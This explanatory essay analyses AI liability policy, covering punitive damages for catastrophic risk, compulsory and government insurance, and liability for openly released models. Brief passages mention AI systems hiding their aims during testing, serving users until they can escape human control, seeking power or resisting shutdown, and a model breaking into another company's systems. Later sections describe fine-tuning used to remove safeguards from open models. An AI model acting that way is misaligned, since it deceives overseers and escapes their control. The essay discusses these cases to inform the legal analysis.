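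Weil expresses the same limit in terms of the number of warning cases per catastrophe. With 1,000 warning cases, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten they can cover only ten times that loss. The invented model has 1,000 warning cases per catastrophe, so if the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, punitive damages can just cover the $10 trillion harm.

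### What American courts allow

No American court could award the $10 billion without changing the law. Weil expects that plaintiffs in most AI cases could not prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require. Ramakrishnan is more hopeful for plaintiffs. Under the modern standard, conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk can be enough. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it argued in court that it knew its model was dangerous, had no way to make it safer and released it anyway.

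Most developers will point to their precautions, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, which makes recklessness hard to show even if the remaining danger was large. Having to show recklessness also gives companies another reason not to test for dangers. Weil would drop this requirement and allow punitive damages in cases of ordinary negligence and strict liability. State courts or legislatures could make this change.

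The Supreme Court's limits are harder to change because they rest on the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered BMW had sold him a repainted car as new. The jury awarded $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The Supreme Court found even that grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to harm, and the penalties the law sets for similar misconduct.

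In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer after a fatal car crash. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. At a nine-to-one ratio, punitive damages in the example's warning case would be $900 million instead of $10 billion. The developer would expect to pay $90 million for a risk that costs society $1 billion.

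*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) poses a greater difficulty for the proposal. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not parties to the case, though it may consider their injuries in judging how reprehensible the conduct was. In Weil's scheme, nearly all of the award reflects possible harm to people who are not parties.

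The Court lets judges give some weight to harm that could have happened but didn't. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in the Philip Morris case, the Court explained that the potential harm had to be to the plaintiff. A catastrophe that killed a million people would kill only a tiny fraction of the people on Earth, so the risk of one adds little to what any one patient in the clinical trial could claim.

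A state could answer that its purpose is to deter companies, not to punish them for anyone's injury. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, writes that the Supreme Court has all but rejected the deterrence rationale and increasingly relies on retribution. But punitive damages are a matter of state law, and Sharkey thinks states keep some freedom to adopt deterrence as a goal.

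Lower courts sometimes use the economists' reasoning too. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), Judge Posner upheld punitive damages of 37 times the compensation against a motel that had knowingly rented out rooms with bedbugs, partly because such a business often escapes detection. Each guest received $186,000. A court would probably scrutinize a $10 billion award much more closely, especially when the plaintiffs' own losses were substantial.

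Under Weil's figures, each patient would receive $20 million for a $100,000 injury. Legislators could reduce the objection that victims would receive far more than they lost by sending some of the money elsewhere. Weil's paper suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, and Hanson later added that much of the extra money should go to a broader recipient than the victims. If the state took the money, though, the developer could argue that the payment was an excessive fine, which the Constitution also forbids.

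Punitive awards against foreign developers can also be hard to enforce. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, but punitive damages would be difficult to include. The highest courts of Germany and Japan have refused to enforce American punitive awards because such awards conflict with basic principles of German and Japanese law.

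### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

The size of the award depends almost entirely on the jury's estimate of the risk. If the jury in the worked example put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would fall from $10 billion to $100 million.

Weil would have experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would use some tests to estimate the probability that the system is capable of it, and others to estimate the probability that a capable system would do it. If there was a 1 in 20 chance that a model could bring down a national power grid, and a 1 in 500 chance that it would do so if it could, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum, because the experts may have missed some of the ways. They could also consider general signs of danger, such as a tendency to seek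 power or resist shutdown.

The second probability is harder to measure because a model that hides its aims may behave well throughout the tests, and the scheme most needs to catch models of this kind.

The jury must estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it at the time of release, with the information the developer had or should have had. In his post on the formula, Weil writes that the experts should not raise their estimate merely because a smaller accident has happened, since nobody knew at release that it would. Elsewhere he defends juries by arguing that they will know more than a regulator would have, because the system has failed and the way it failed shows how risky it was.

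These two statements are hard to combine. An investigation after the accident may uncover a flaw that the developer should have found, and the jury can properly consider it. But the jury would have to ignore that the flaw led to an accident, and jurors who had just heard from 100 sick patients might be unable to do that.

Weil has two further replies to those who doubt that juries can do this. He argues that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, even if its supporters never state a number. He also told Filan that juries need not be accurate as long as they don't consistently err too high or too low, because a company deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award.

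The first reply is right, but a regulator can require a cheap precaution without knowing the exact risk, whereas a jury has to name a sum. The second reply fails when some awards are larger than the company can pay. Suppose nine juries out of ten would award $1 billion in the worked example and the tenth would award $91 billion. The average award is the correct $10 billion, but a company worth $50 billion could pay only $50 billion of the largest award, so it would pay $5.9 billion on average. Such a spread is quite possible because experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk.

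### Fewer warnings without less danger

A developer could respond to the scheme by preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In the worked example, it might train the model to avoid the behaviour that leads to the $100 million accident. Suppose this cuts the chance of that accident from 10% to 1% but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged.

The developer halves its expected punitive damages without changing the likelihood of the catastrophe. *C_T* falls from $10 million to $1 million, so the formula raises the award from $10 billion to $100 billion, which would keep the expected payment at $1 billion if the developer could pay in full. But the developer is worth only $50 billion, so its expected payment is now 1% of that, or $500 million.

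The elasticity terms do not prevent this. They divide the money between different kinds of warning case, which encourages a company to work first on the accidents most closely related to the catastrophe. But they compare each case only with the average. If preventing small accidents of any kind barely reduced the large risk, *E_P* and *E_A* would both be tiny and would still cancel out.

Weil accepts that the cheapest measures against small harms may not reduce large ones to the same extent, and that some catastrophes may come without warning. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but a possibility he raises gives some reason to expect the second. An AI system that understood its situation better than the one in the clinical trial might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. If so, the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe would produce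 the fewest lawsuits beforehand. If warnings turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring government approval of models, as for new drugs.

Other warnings may do too little damage to support a lawsuit. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, which clearly demonstrated that a model could get out of its developer's control. Ramakrishnan describes a similar hypothetical in which a model keeps entering a company's database without damaging it, and the company spends heavily on investigating and protecting itself. The company has no claim under existing tort law. In Weil's formula, *C_P* and the punitive damages would both be zero, however close the incident came to a disaster.

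### Later work and alternatives

Weil's revised paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. A talk he was to give at Harvard College in February 2026 combined punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). The proposal also depends on Congress leaving the states free to act. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

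The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act instead applies its special liability rule after a catastrophe, for example once a developer's models have killed 100 people. A rich developer could pay for 100 deaths, so the rule can still deter disasters of that size. It is a weaker deterrent against a disaster that kills a million people, because the developer couldn't pay full compensation.

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages that would not require a jury to estimate the probability of catastrophe. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would pay more if it had failed to look for and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. After a catastrophe, it could also owe more for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer had used, and its directors and officers could be personally liable. Courts can check for these failures much more easily than they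 can calculate *N*. But a developer that avoided all of them would pay nothing extra for the danger that remained, which is what Weil most wants to charge for.

An essay in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability", under which other frontier companies would help pay what the responsible company could not. This would give them a reason to watch one another's safety practices. But the arrangement would raise the limit on payment only modestly. Five companies worth $50 billion each could pay $250 billion between them, or 2.5% of the cost of the $10 trillion catastrophe.

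## Compulsory insurance and the state as insurer

Proposals for AI liability often include a duty to insure, for two reasons. The simpler reason is that insurance lets a developer pay damages greater than its own worth. A developer worth $5 billion can pay a $20 billion judgment if it holds $15 billion of insurance. Insurers also charge for a risk before anyone is hurt, so a developer that wants a lower premium has to show that it has become safer.

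In November 2025, Bengio (2025), one of the scientists behind the 2023 call, wrote on Bluesky that insuring AI developers against liability "could be an excellent market-based incentive" for them to work safely and answer for the results. The post linked to a Financial Times article headlined "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance", but Bengio described insurance more mildly, as an option worth considering.

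### From required cover to safer models

The $5 billion company in the earlier example could cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point for $60 million. Without insurance, the company skips the precaution because it would save only $50 million. If a law made the company buy $20 billion of cover and the premium matched the risk, the precaution would also take $200 million off the premium (1% of $20 billion), and the company would pay for it. The company would still reject a precaution that cost $300 million, although society would gain a net $700 million from it.

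Compulsory insurance works only if the company is liable for the harm, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Weil and Arnold made this point to California's policy working group in comments that LawAI published. The group's draft report had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of their risks.

The insurer then has to estimate the risk, which is called underwriting. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes, so an insurer would have to model how one might happen, as insurers already do for nuclear plants. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they have thought of them. They suffered ruinous losses from disasters they had not thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures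 of the COVID-19 pandemic, which governments did not foresee either.

Even a good estimate of the risk may not make it insurable. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so the premiums of many owners can pay for the losses of a few. But a worm that ruins hospital equipment across the country produces all the claims at once. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares this risk to terrorism and pandemics because one faulty model could cause thousands of losses among unrelated policyholders.

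Insurance can also make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If the insurer cannot tell whether the $5 billion company took the $60 million precaution, it charges the same premium either way, and the company skips the precaution as before. The company may also take less care to prevent smaller accidents than it did without insurance, because a $20 billion policy with a fixed premium would fully cover a $3 billion accident that the company would otherwise have to pay for itself.

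Insurers limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the business and making safety measures a condition of cover. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that this will work for AI. According to Trout, their 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draws on the record of cyber insurance to argue that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular AI company. Trout replies that an insurer can demand a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. Crude premiums based on the size of a company's operations would also discourage it from deploying risky systems too widely. But an insurer that doesn't know which safeguards work may demand the wrong ones.

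### What insurers offer now

Insurers are mostly moving away from covering AI. According to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*, the Financial Times reported in late 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liability. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property.

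The main exclusion removes cover for bodily injury and other harms, according to the law firm Fenwick. The Insurance Services Office (2025) also wrote a narrower exclusion that applies only to "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. The definition of generative AI is broad, covering any machine-learning model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

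CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Policies without an exclusion are still generally thought to cover AI. A few insurers, including CFC and Munich Re, sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but these pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Less is known about frontier developers' insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which would pay for 3% of the damage from the $10 billion hospital worm. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude critical infrastructure failures, so a policy might pay nothing for a large cyberattack. Insurers told Trout they might cover a developer for a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Probably no insurer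 would sell cover much above $500 million.

### Who would have to insure, and with whom

Weil wants the required insurance cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The developer of a model that could help someone break into hospital networks would need far more cover than the developer of one that could only draft letters. The requirement would also support his scheme for punitive damages, because a company with more insurance can pay a larger award after a warning case. But someone would have to measure the capabilities, and current tests can miss dangerous ones. Insurers are also less likely to offer cover as the required sum grows.

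Trout would apply the duty to insure to a few frontier developers and a short list of catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up with an interest in such a law, but says that it did not fund the research. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions for infrastructure failures or for biological and chemical weapons. It could not buy this cover from a captive (an insurer that is owned by the company it covers and has no other customers), because a captive would have little reason to challenge its parent's decisions.

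Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, because ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover them. If developers did not form one, the government could force insurance companies to cover them jointly. Either way, one insurer would probably cover the whole frontier industry. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout uses fire insurance to explain the advantage of this. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. An insurer of all frontier developers would similarly gain from safety research that any of them could use. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that such a mutual enforce standards and have its members review one another's incidents.

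The $2 billion in insurance would add little to the largest companies' ability to pay damages, since Alphabet and Microsoft could pay that much themselves. Trout doesn't think that inability to pay is their main problem. The case for insuring them depends on the insurer judging risk more strictly than managers who are overconfident or racing their competitors. A mutual may not be that strict, because its customers would also own it. Trout's main evidence that it could be comes from nuclear power.

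### The Price-Anderson Act

Insurers would not cover early nuclear power plants, so in September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what a plant's owner could owe for an accident. Today an owner must also hold insurance and help pay for accidents at other plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the current figures.

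- Each site has $500 million of private cover. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
- If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay this only after an accident. With 95 reactors, it comes to about $15 billion.
- If that may not be enough, each owner can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
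- Beyond this, Congress has to consider whether further relief is needed.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that the first two layers add up to $15.5 billion, and the 5% surcharge brings the total to more than $16 billion. Above that limit, the Act does not promise victims any particular sum, and they would have to wait for Congress to decide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* nevertheless describes the government as the third layer.

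A nuclear site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2% of its private cover. At the premium rates of 6% to 10% that insurers mentioned to Trout, $300 million of AI cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year.

Under the shared layer, an accident at one owner's plant could cost every other owner $158 million per reactor, so each has a reason to worry about the others' safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry polices itself. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants, and a separate industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also inspects them. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

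The scheme's best-known test was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs reached about $71 million, according to the NRC, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The private layer was then $140 million, so the costs never reached the shared layer or the cap.

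European countries that belong to the Paris Convention also cover nuclear accidents in layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million backed by the member states together. It also warns that a similar scheme for AI would lead to disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A faulty model may do damage in thousands of places over several months, which makes it harder to define as a single incident than a reactor accident with a clear place and date.

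### Is a cap a subsidy?

In the companion paper on nuclear power, Trout recommends similar rules for AI events that cause a catastrophe or could easily have caused one. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. Its liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else. Insurers could then commit all their available money to covering the developer, without keeping some back for claims against its suppliers and customers.

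A cap leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any loss above it. A $10 trillion catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening has an expected cost of $1 billion. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which a cap would add little. A developer insured up to that amount would pay $20 million if its premium accurately reflected the risk, and nothing for the other $980 million of expected harm.

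Trout answers that every company's liability is already limited to what the company is worth. An uninsured developer worth $50 billion would expect to pay only $5 million for this risk, so the capped but insured developer has four times as much reason to prevent the catastrophe. This is right if the cap is well above the developer's own worth, as Trout recommends, and if someone will sell the insurance. But Trout estimates in the 2025 article that no company can buy more than $20 billion of coverage. A cap at that level would cut the developer's expected payment to $2 million, giving it less reason to prevent the catastrophe than if it had no cap and no insurance.

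Trout also argues that a much higher cap would not make developers more careful, only less active. This is a weak argument for a cap because, as Shavell showed, one purpose of strict liability is to stop activities that do society more harm than good.

The objection has support in the US government. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to make the government a "liability shield" for AI companies, saying "We cannot absolve you of responsibility", as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) replies that a government can demand security measures, transparency and premiums in return for its support, and that the Price-Anderson system has earned the US government a modest profit. The second point is weaker than the first, because anyone who insures against a very rare disaster makes a profit until it happens,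 even if the price is far too low.

### The state as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme for risks that no private insurer can cover. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would cover the damages if a catastrophe followed. In the example above, an accurate fee for full cover would be $1 billion. Weil's scheme would charge the same expected amount through a $10 billion award, but only if a warning case happened first. Trout's fee would be due even without one, and a developer worth $50 billion could pay it.

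For extinction, the fee would simply be a tax on taking the risk, since the government would have nobody to compensate.

The size of a training run would be its "effective compute", the number of arithmetic operations multiplied by a factor for the training method's efficiency. This avoids a weakness of the ARCH Act's threshold, since a company could not escape the fee just by finding a more efficient method. A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate their probabilities in a regular, perhaps annual, survey.

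Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents predict that 20% of the group will call a disaster likely, and 35% do, those who called it likely earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think, so each expects their honest answer to be more common than predicted. The method works only if most respondents are honest, so independent experts would have to greatly outnumber developers. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and it would fine respondents who colluded.

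Some of the money would go to safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many backers. Under the standard formula, if ten developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $100 million in total, while a project with $10 million from one developer would get nothing extra from the government.

Trout criticises the fees the US government once charged nuclear plants for its guarantee, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower its fee. The AI fee could have a similar fault. Trout's sample survey question is about the likelihood of a disaster from a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for training runs of equal size. The survey could cover each developer's safeguards instead,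 but the independent experts would then need to know what those safeguards were.

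## Liability for openly released models

An insurer can inspect a developer's safeguards and charge less for a model with good ones, but this works only if the safeguards stay in place. When a company releases a model openly, it publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's outputs. Anyone can then download, run and change the model, and some people will remove the safeguards. If someone uses an altered copy to injure people, the company that published the original may be the only party with enough money to pay the victims, even though it may be several steps removed from the injury.

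### What the scientists said about open release

Neither the October 2023 paper nor the *Science* version includes a separate demand about liability for open release. In October, Bengio and colleagues wanted frontier developers and owners to be held liable for harms "from their models", but a copy that someone else has retrained may no longer count as the developer's model. The word "owners" does little to clarify who would be liable, since thousands of people may hold copies.

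The October paper comes closest to the subject in its further measures for exceptionally capable future systems, which include access controls and security against state-level hackers until adequate protections are ready. A company cannot meet either requirement for weights it has put on the internet. The authors therefore implied that governments might have to forbid the open release of such systems for a time, but this would restrict access and would not depend on anyone suing. The examples BetaKit gives from the policy supplement, such as licensing and audits, do not address open release either.

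Two of the scientists behind the call discussed open models elsewhere. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) urged lawmakers to act quickly, partly because the spread of open-source language models would make rules harder to enforce. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) addressed responsibility more directly. A lifelong supporter of open source, he described an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could take the model back. Bengio thought that developers of much more advanced open models should have to do more than prohibit illegal activity in their terms of service. His argument supports more care before release but does not settle who should compensate victims afterwards.

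### From release to injury

In the hospital example, suppose the developer publishes the weights of its model, which refuses to write malicious code. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on new examples until it no longer refuses, and posts the altered copy online under a false name. A criminal downloads it and uses it to write the worm that does $10 billion of damage.

People have fine-tuned many open models to disable their safeguards or perform harmful tasks, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an expert review of AI risks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the largest models take considerable resources to run and fine-tune. However, one person's altered copy can spread to everyone else. The developer can publish a safer version, but the main review, *International AI Safety Report* (2025),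 notes that nothing guarantees people will switch to it.

The hospital would first have to show that the developer was careless, and open release makes this harder. When the weights were private, the $50 million safeguard was worth buying because it halved the 2% chance of the worm. After an open release, criminals can easily get a copy without the safeguard, so suppose it cuts the chance only from 2% to 1.9%. It then prevents $10 million in expected harm, which is less than it costs, so under the Hand formula the developer was not careless to omit it.

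The hospital could argue instead that the developer should have used a precaution that survives fine-tuning. Filtering dangerous topics out of the training data may be one, since fine-tuning does not easily give a model the knowledge that was filtered out. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that filtering prevents misuse more robustly than methods that skilled users can reverse, but it describes the protections for open models as immature overall. Filtering may also work less well against hacking than against virology, because defenders of computer networks need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

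The remaining argument is that the developer should not have published the weights. This is easier to win than the claim that a company should have kept its model off the market altogether, because the developer could have kept the weights private and sold access over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A jury would have to weigh the extra danger of publishing the weights against what the public gained beyond what paid access would have offered. Industry practice would be little help. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and countries, and that there is no common standard for deciding when to release a model openly.

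The developer could reply that closed models are vulnerable too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both Llama 2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. The comparison is fair for fine-tuning itself, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect what a customer is training the model to do and close the account, while the publisher of open weights can do neither.

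Next, the developer would blame the hobbyist. Arnold warned the Senate forum that courts may find that altering a model, or using it criminally, breaks the chain of causation. But foreseeable misuse usually does not excuse a defendant, and any company that publishes weights today knows that someone will try to remove the safeguards. Product liability law is more favourable to the developer. American courts traditionally hold a seller liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change, although many disregard changes the seller could foresee.

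Even if the model's licence forbids hacking, it cannot take away the hospital's claim, because the hospital never agreed to it. The licence might let the developer sue the hobbyist for breaking its terms, but this is uncertain. Software licences often rely on copyright to be enforceable, and according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), model weights probably do not qualify for copyright.

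The criminal is plainly liable to the hospital, but the police may never find the criminal, who is unlikely to be able to pay $10 billion.

Proving that the worm came from this model may be the hardest step. A criminal's requests to a closed model would leave a record on the developer's servers, but running an open model on a private computer leaves no such record, and fine-tuning can remove any hidden mark that the developer put in the model's output. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) finds surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models, and suggests that one reason may be the difficulty of proving a link to the modification. The scarcity of cases is therefore weak evidence that modified models are harmless.

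### Theft and publication

A criminal can also get the weights of a closed model if someone steals or leaks them. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked a week after the company announced the model, while it was sharing them only with approved researchers. Arnold asked Congress to consider making developers strictly liable when criminals misuse stolen or openly published weights, or imposing a duty to keep weights secure.

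Arnold warned against punishing the loss of weights without also restricting their publication. Suppose a company that keeps its weights private faces a 1% chance that thieves will take them and do $10 billion of damage, and that publishing them would raise the chance of such damage to 2%. If the company is strictly liable only for theft, publishing the weights would save it $100 million in expected liability while doubling the chance of damage.

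Strict liability for both would remove this reward, but it would also burden open development, which Arnold called a major source of innovation. Arnold therefore suggested that Congress could either let developers apply for a safe harbour, which would protect them from liability if they met certain conditions, or impose strict liability only on the largest developers, leaving out smaller and more decentralised open-source platforms.

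Arnold did not specify the conditions for the safe harbour, and its value would depend on them. For example, a developer might have to show that its model remained safe after independent testers tried to remove the safeguards. If the developer only had to describe its safeguards, victims would lose their claims and get little safety in return.

### How bills and directives treat modified copies

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, assigned responsibility for modified copies of a model based on spending. A developer that spent more than $100 million training a model would also have had to take care that modified copies did not cause critical harm. Anyone else who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a copy, using enough computing power, would have taken over the developer's duties for that copy. The hobbyist might have spent a few hundred dollars, so the original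 developer would have remained responsible.

This makes sense for safeguards, because removing them is cheap and easy to foresee. Someone who spends $10 million on fine-tuning is more likely to add abilities that the original developer could not have tested for. But training costs fall quickly. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that a company could cross the $100 million threshold and stay regulated, while a competitor could train an equally capable model six months later for less than $100 million and escape the rules.

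SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a model quickly, but only while it was under their control. Bengio said this exception was there to let open-source developers comply. Mozilla (2024) objected that the bill's definition of an open-source model was too narrow, because many developers publish their weights with legal or technical restrictions.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that gives away a model for research would probably qualify. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may not, and courts will have to decide such cases. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product and a defect in the software injures someone, the manufacturer is liable and the software's developers are not.

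The directive also says that a company becomes the manufacturer of a modified product if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market. *The Open-Weight Paradox* relies on such rules when it argues that responsibility falls most concretely on businesses that deploy modified models. This approach works when a company sells a medical chatbot based on an open model, but it does little for someone injured by the worm, because the hobbyist sells nothing and nobody knows who the hobbyist is.

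The ARCH Act, the model bill on catastrophes, instead keeps the original developer responsible. For five years after release, a frontier developer that publishes weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or any model derived from it. If the worm appeared in the third year, the developer would have to pay. The hobbyist would not be liable under the bill, though the hospital could still sue the hobbyist under ordinary tort law.

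The five-year limit gives the developer and its insurer a date when liability ends, and by then newer models will probably have overtaken the old one. But the Future of Life Institute did not make clear how this clause relates to the bill's general rule of strict liability, which has neither a foreseeability condition nor a five-year limit. If the open-release clause replaces the general rule, a company that publishes its weights has less liability than one whose weights are stolen. That would be a milder version of the reward that Arnold warned against. If the clause only adds to the general rule, the five-year limit may not protect anyone. The institute's summary presents the clause as a responsibility that comes with open release, which suggests that the institute did not intend to favour publication.

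The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, also covers smaller harms but requires proof that the model was defective. A developer can defend itself by proving that someone else substantially altered the model, that the alteration caused the injury, and that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the change in the model's behaviour. Routine fine-tuning does not count, nor does any modification that the developer should have known the release would enable.

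This defence would almost never succeed where someone had merely removed the safeguards. It might succeed if, for example, a weapons laboratory had trained the model on secret data, giving it an ability that no outsider could have predicted. Under the bill, courts must also consider whether the safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning, and whether the developer had tested for this.

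The record-keeping clause could also unintentionally hurt open developers. It requires developers to keep records for six years, including logs of how the model behaves, and allows courts to hold missing records against them. A company that has published its weights cannot log what others do with them, so the missing logs would count against every open developer unless courts allowed for this.

### Whether open developers deserve an exemption

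Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, opposed any exemption for open models and argued that developers and deployers should be liable for harm from both the intended uses and the foreseeable misuses of their systems. This is close to applying the scientists' foreseeability condition to open models.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded that some highly capable models may pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness, and that developers should not open-source such models, at least at first. They recommended exploring other ways to share a model that keep some of those benefits. Their argument helps a plaintiff like the hospital because it describes an alternative the developer could have chosen.

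Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that governments should regulate applications of AI, because this would focus the law on real harms and make "those most responsible directly liable". His later essay, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), compared a model to a web browser or a calculator, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it. He warned that if the makers of general-purpose tools were held responsible for what users did, only big businesses could afford to make them. Mozilla and the open-model organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face jointly wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

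The criminal and the hobbyist are more to blame than the developer, but if only they are liable, the hospital receives no compensation and the developer has no financial reason to weigh the danger before publishing the model. The word processor is also a weak comparison for the most capable models, because a kidnapper can write the note by hand, but a criminal might be unable to write the worm without the model.

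Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes between releasing a model, which means making its weights and code available, and deploying it. It criticizes SB 1047 for using both words without defining them. A file of weights injures nobody until someone runs it. Anthrax is also harmless while it stays in a sealed vial, but Florida's highest court held that a laboratory must guard its anthrax.

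A better argument for open developers is that the law should count only the risk a release adds to what people could already do. In a report on open models, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, reviewed the evidence on weapons information and judged it unclear how much such models offered beyond closed models and search engines. SB 1047 reflected part of this argument. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

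OpenAI used similar reasoning when it released its open model GPT-OSS in 2025. According to Ben Brooks's essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the closed models already available. Brooks warns that holding back the best models over speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism", with the most capable AI behind paywalls.

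Negligence law already has a similar requirement, since the hospital must prove that the release made a difference. If the criminal could just as easily have used another model, the hospital may lose. But suppose five companies publish equally dangerous models in the same month. Each can argue that its release added no risk because the criminal could have used any of the other four, even though the five releases together created all of the risk. A legislature could avoid this result by requiring that each model be compared with the tools available before the first of the five releases.

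Open models also bring benefits that the developer does not capture, which strengthens the case against making the developer pay for every injury. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, credits open models with making AI more transparent, letting many more people test for flaws, and reducing market concentration.

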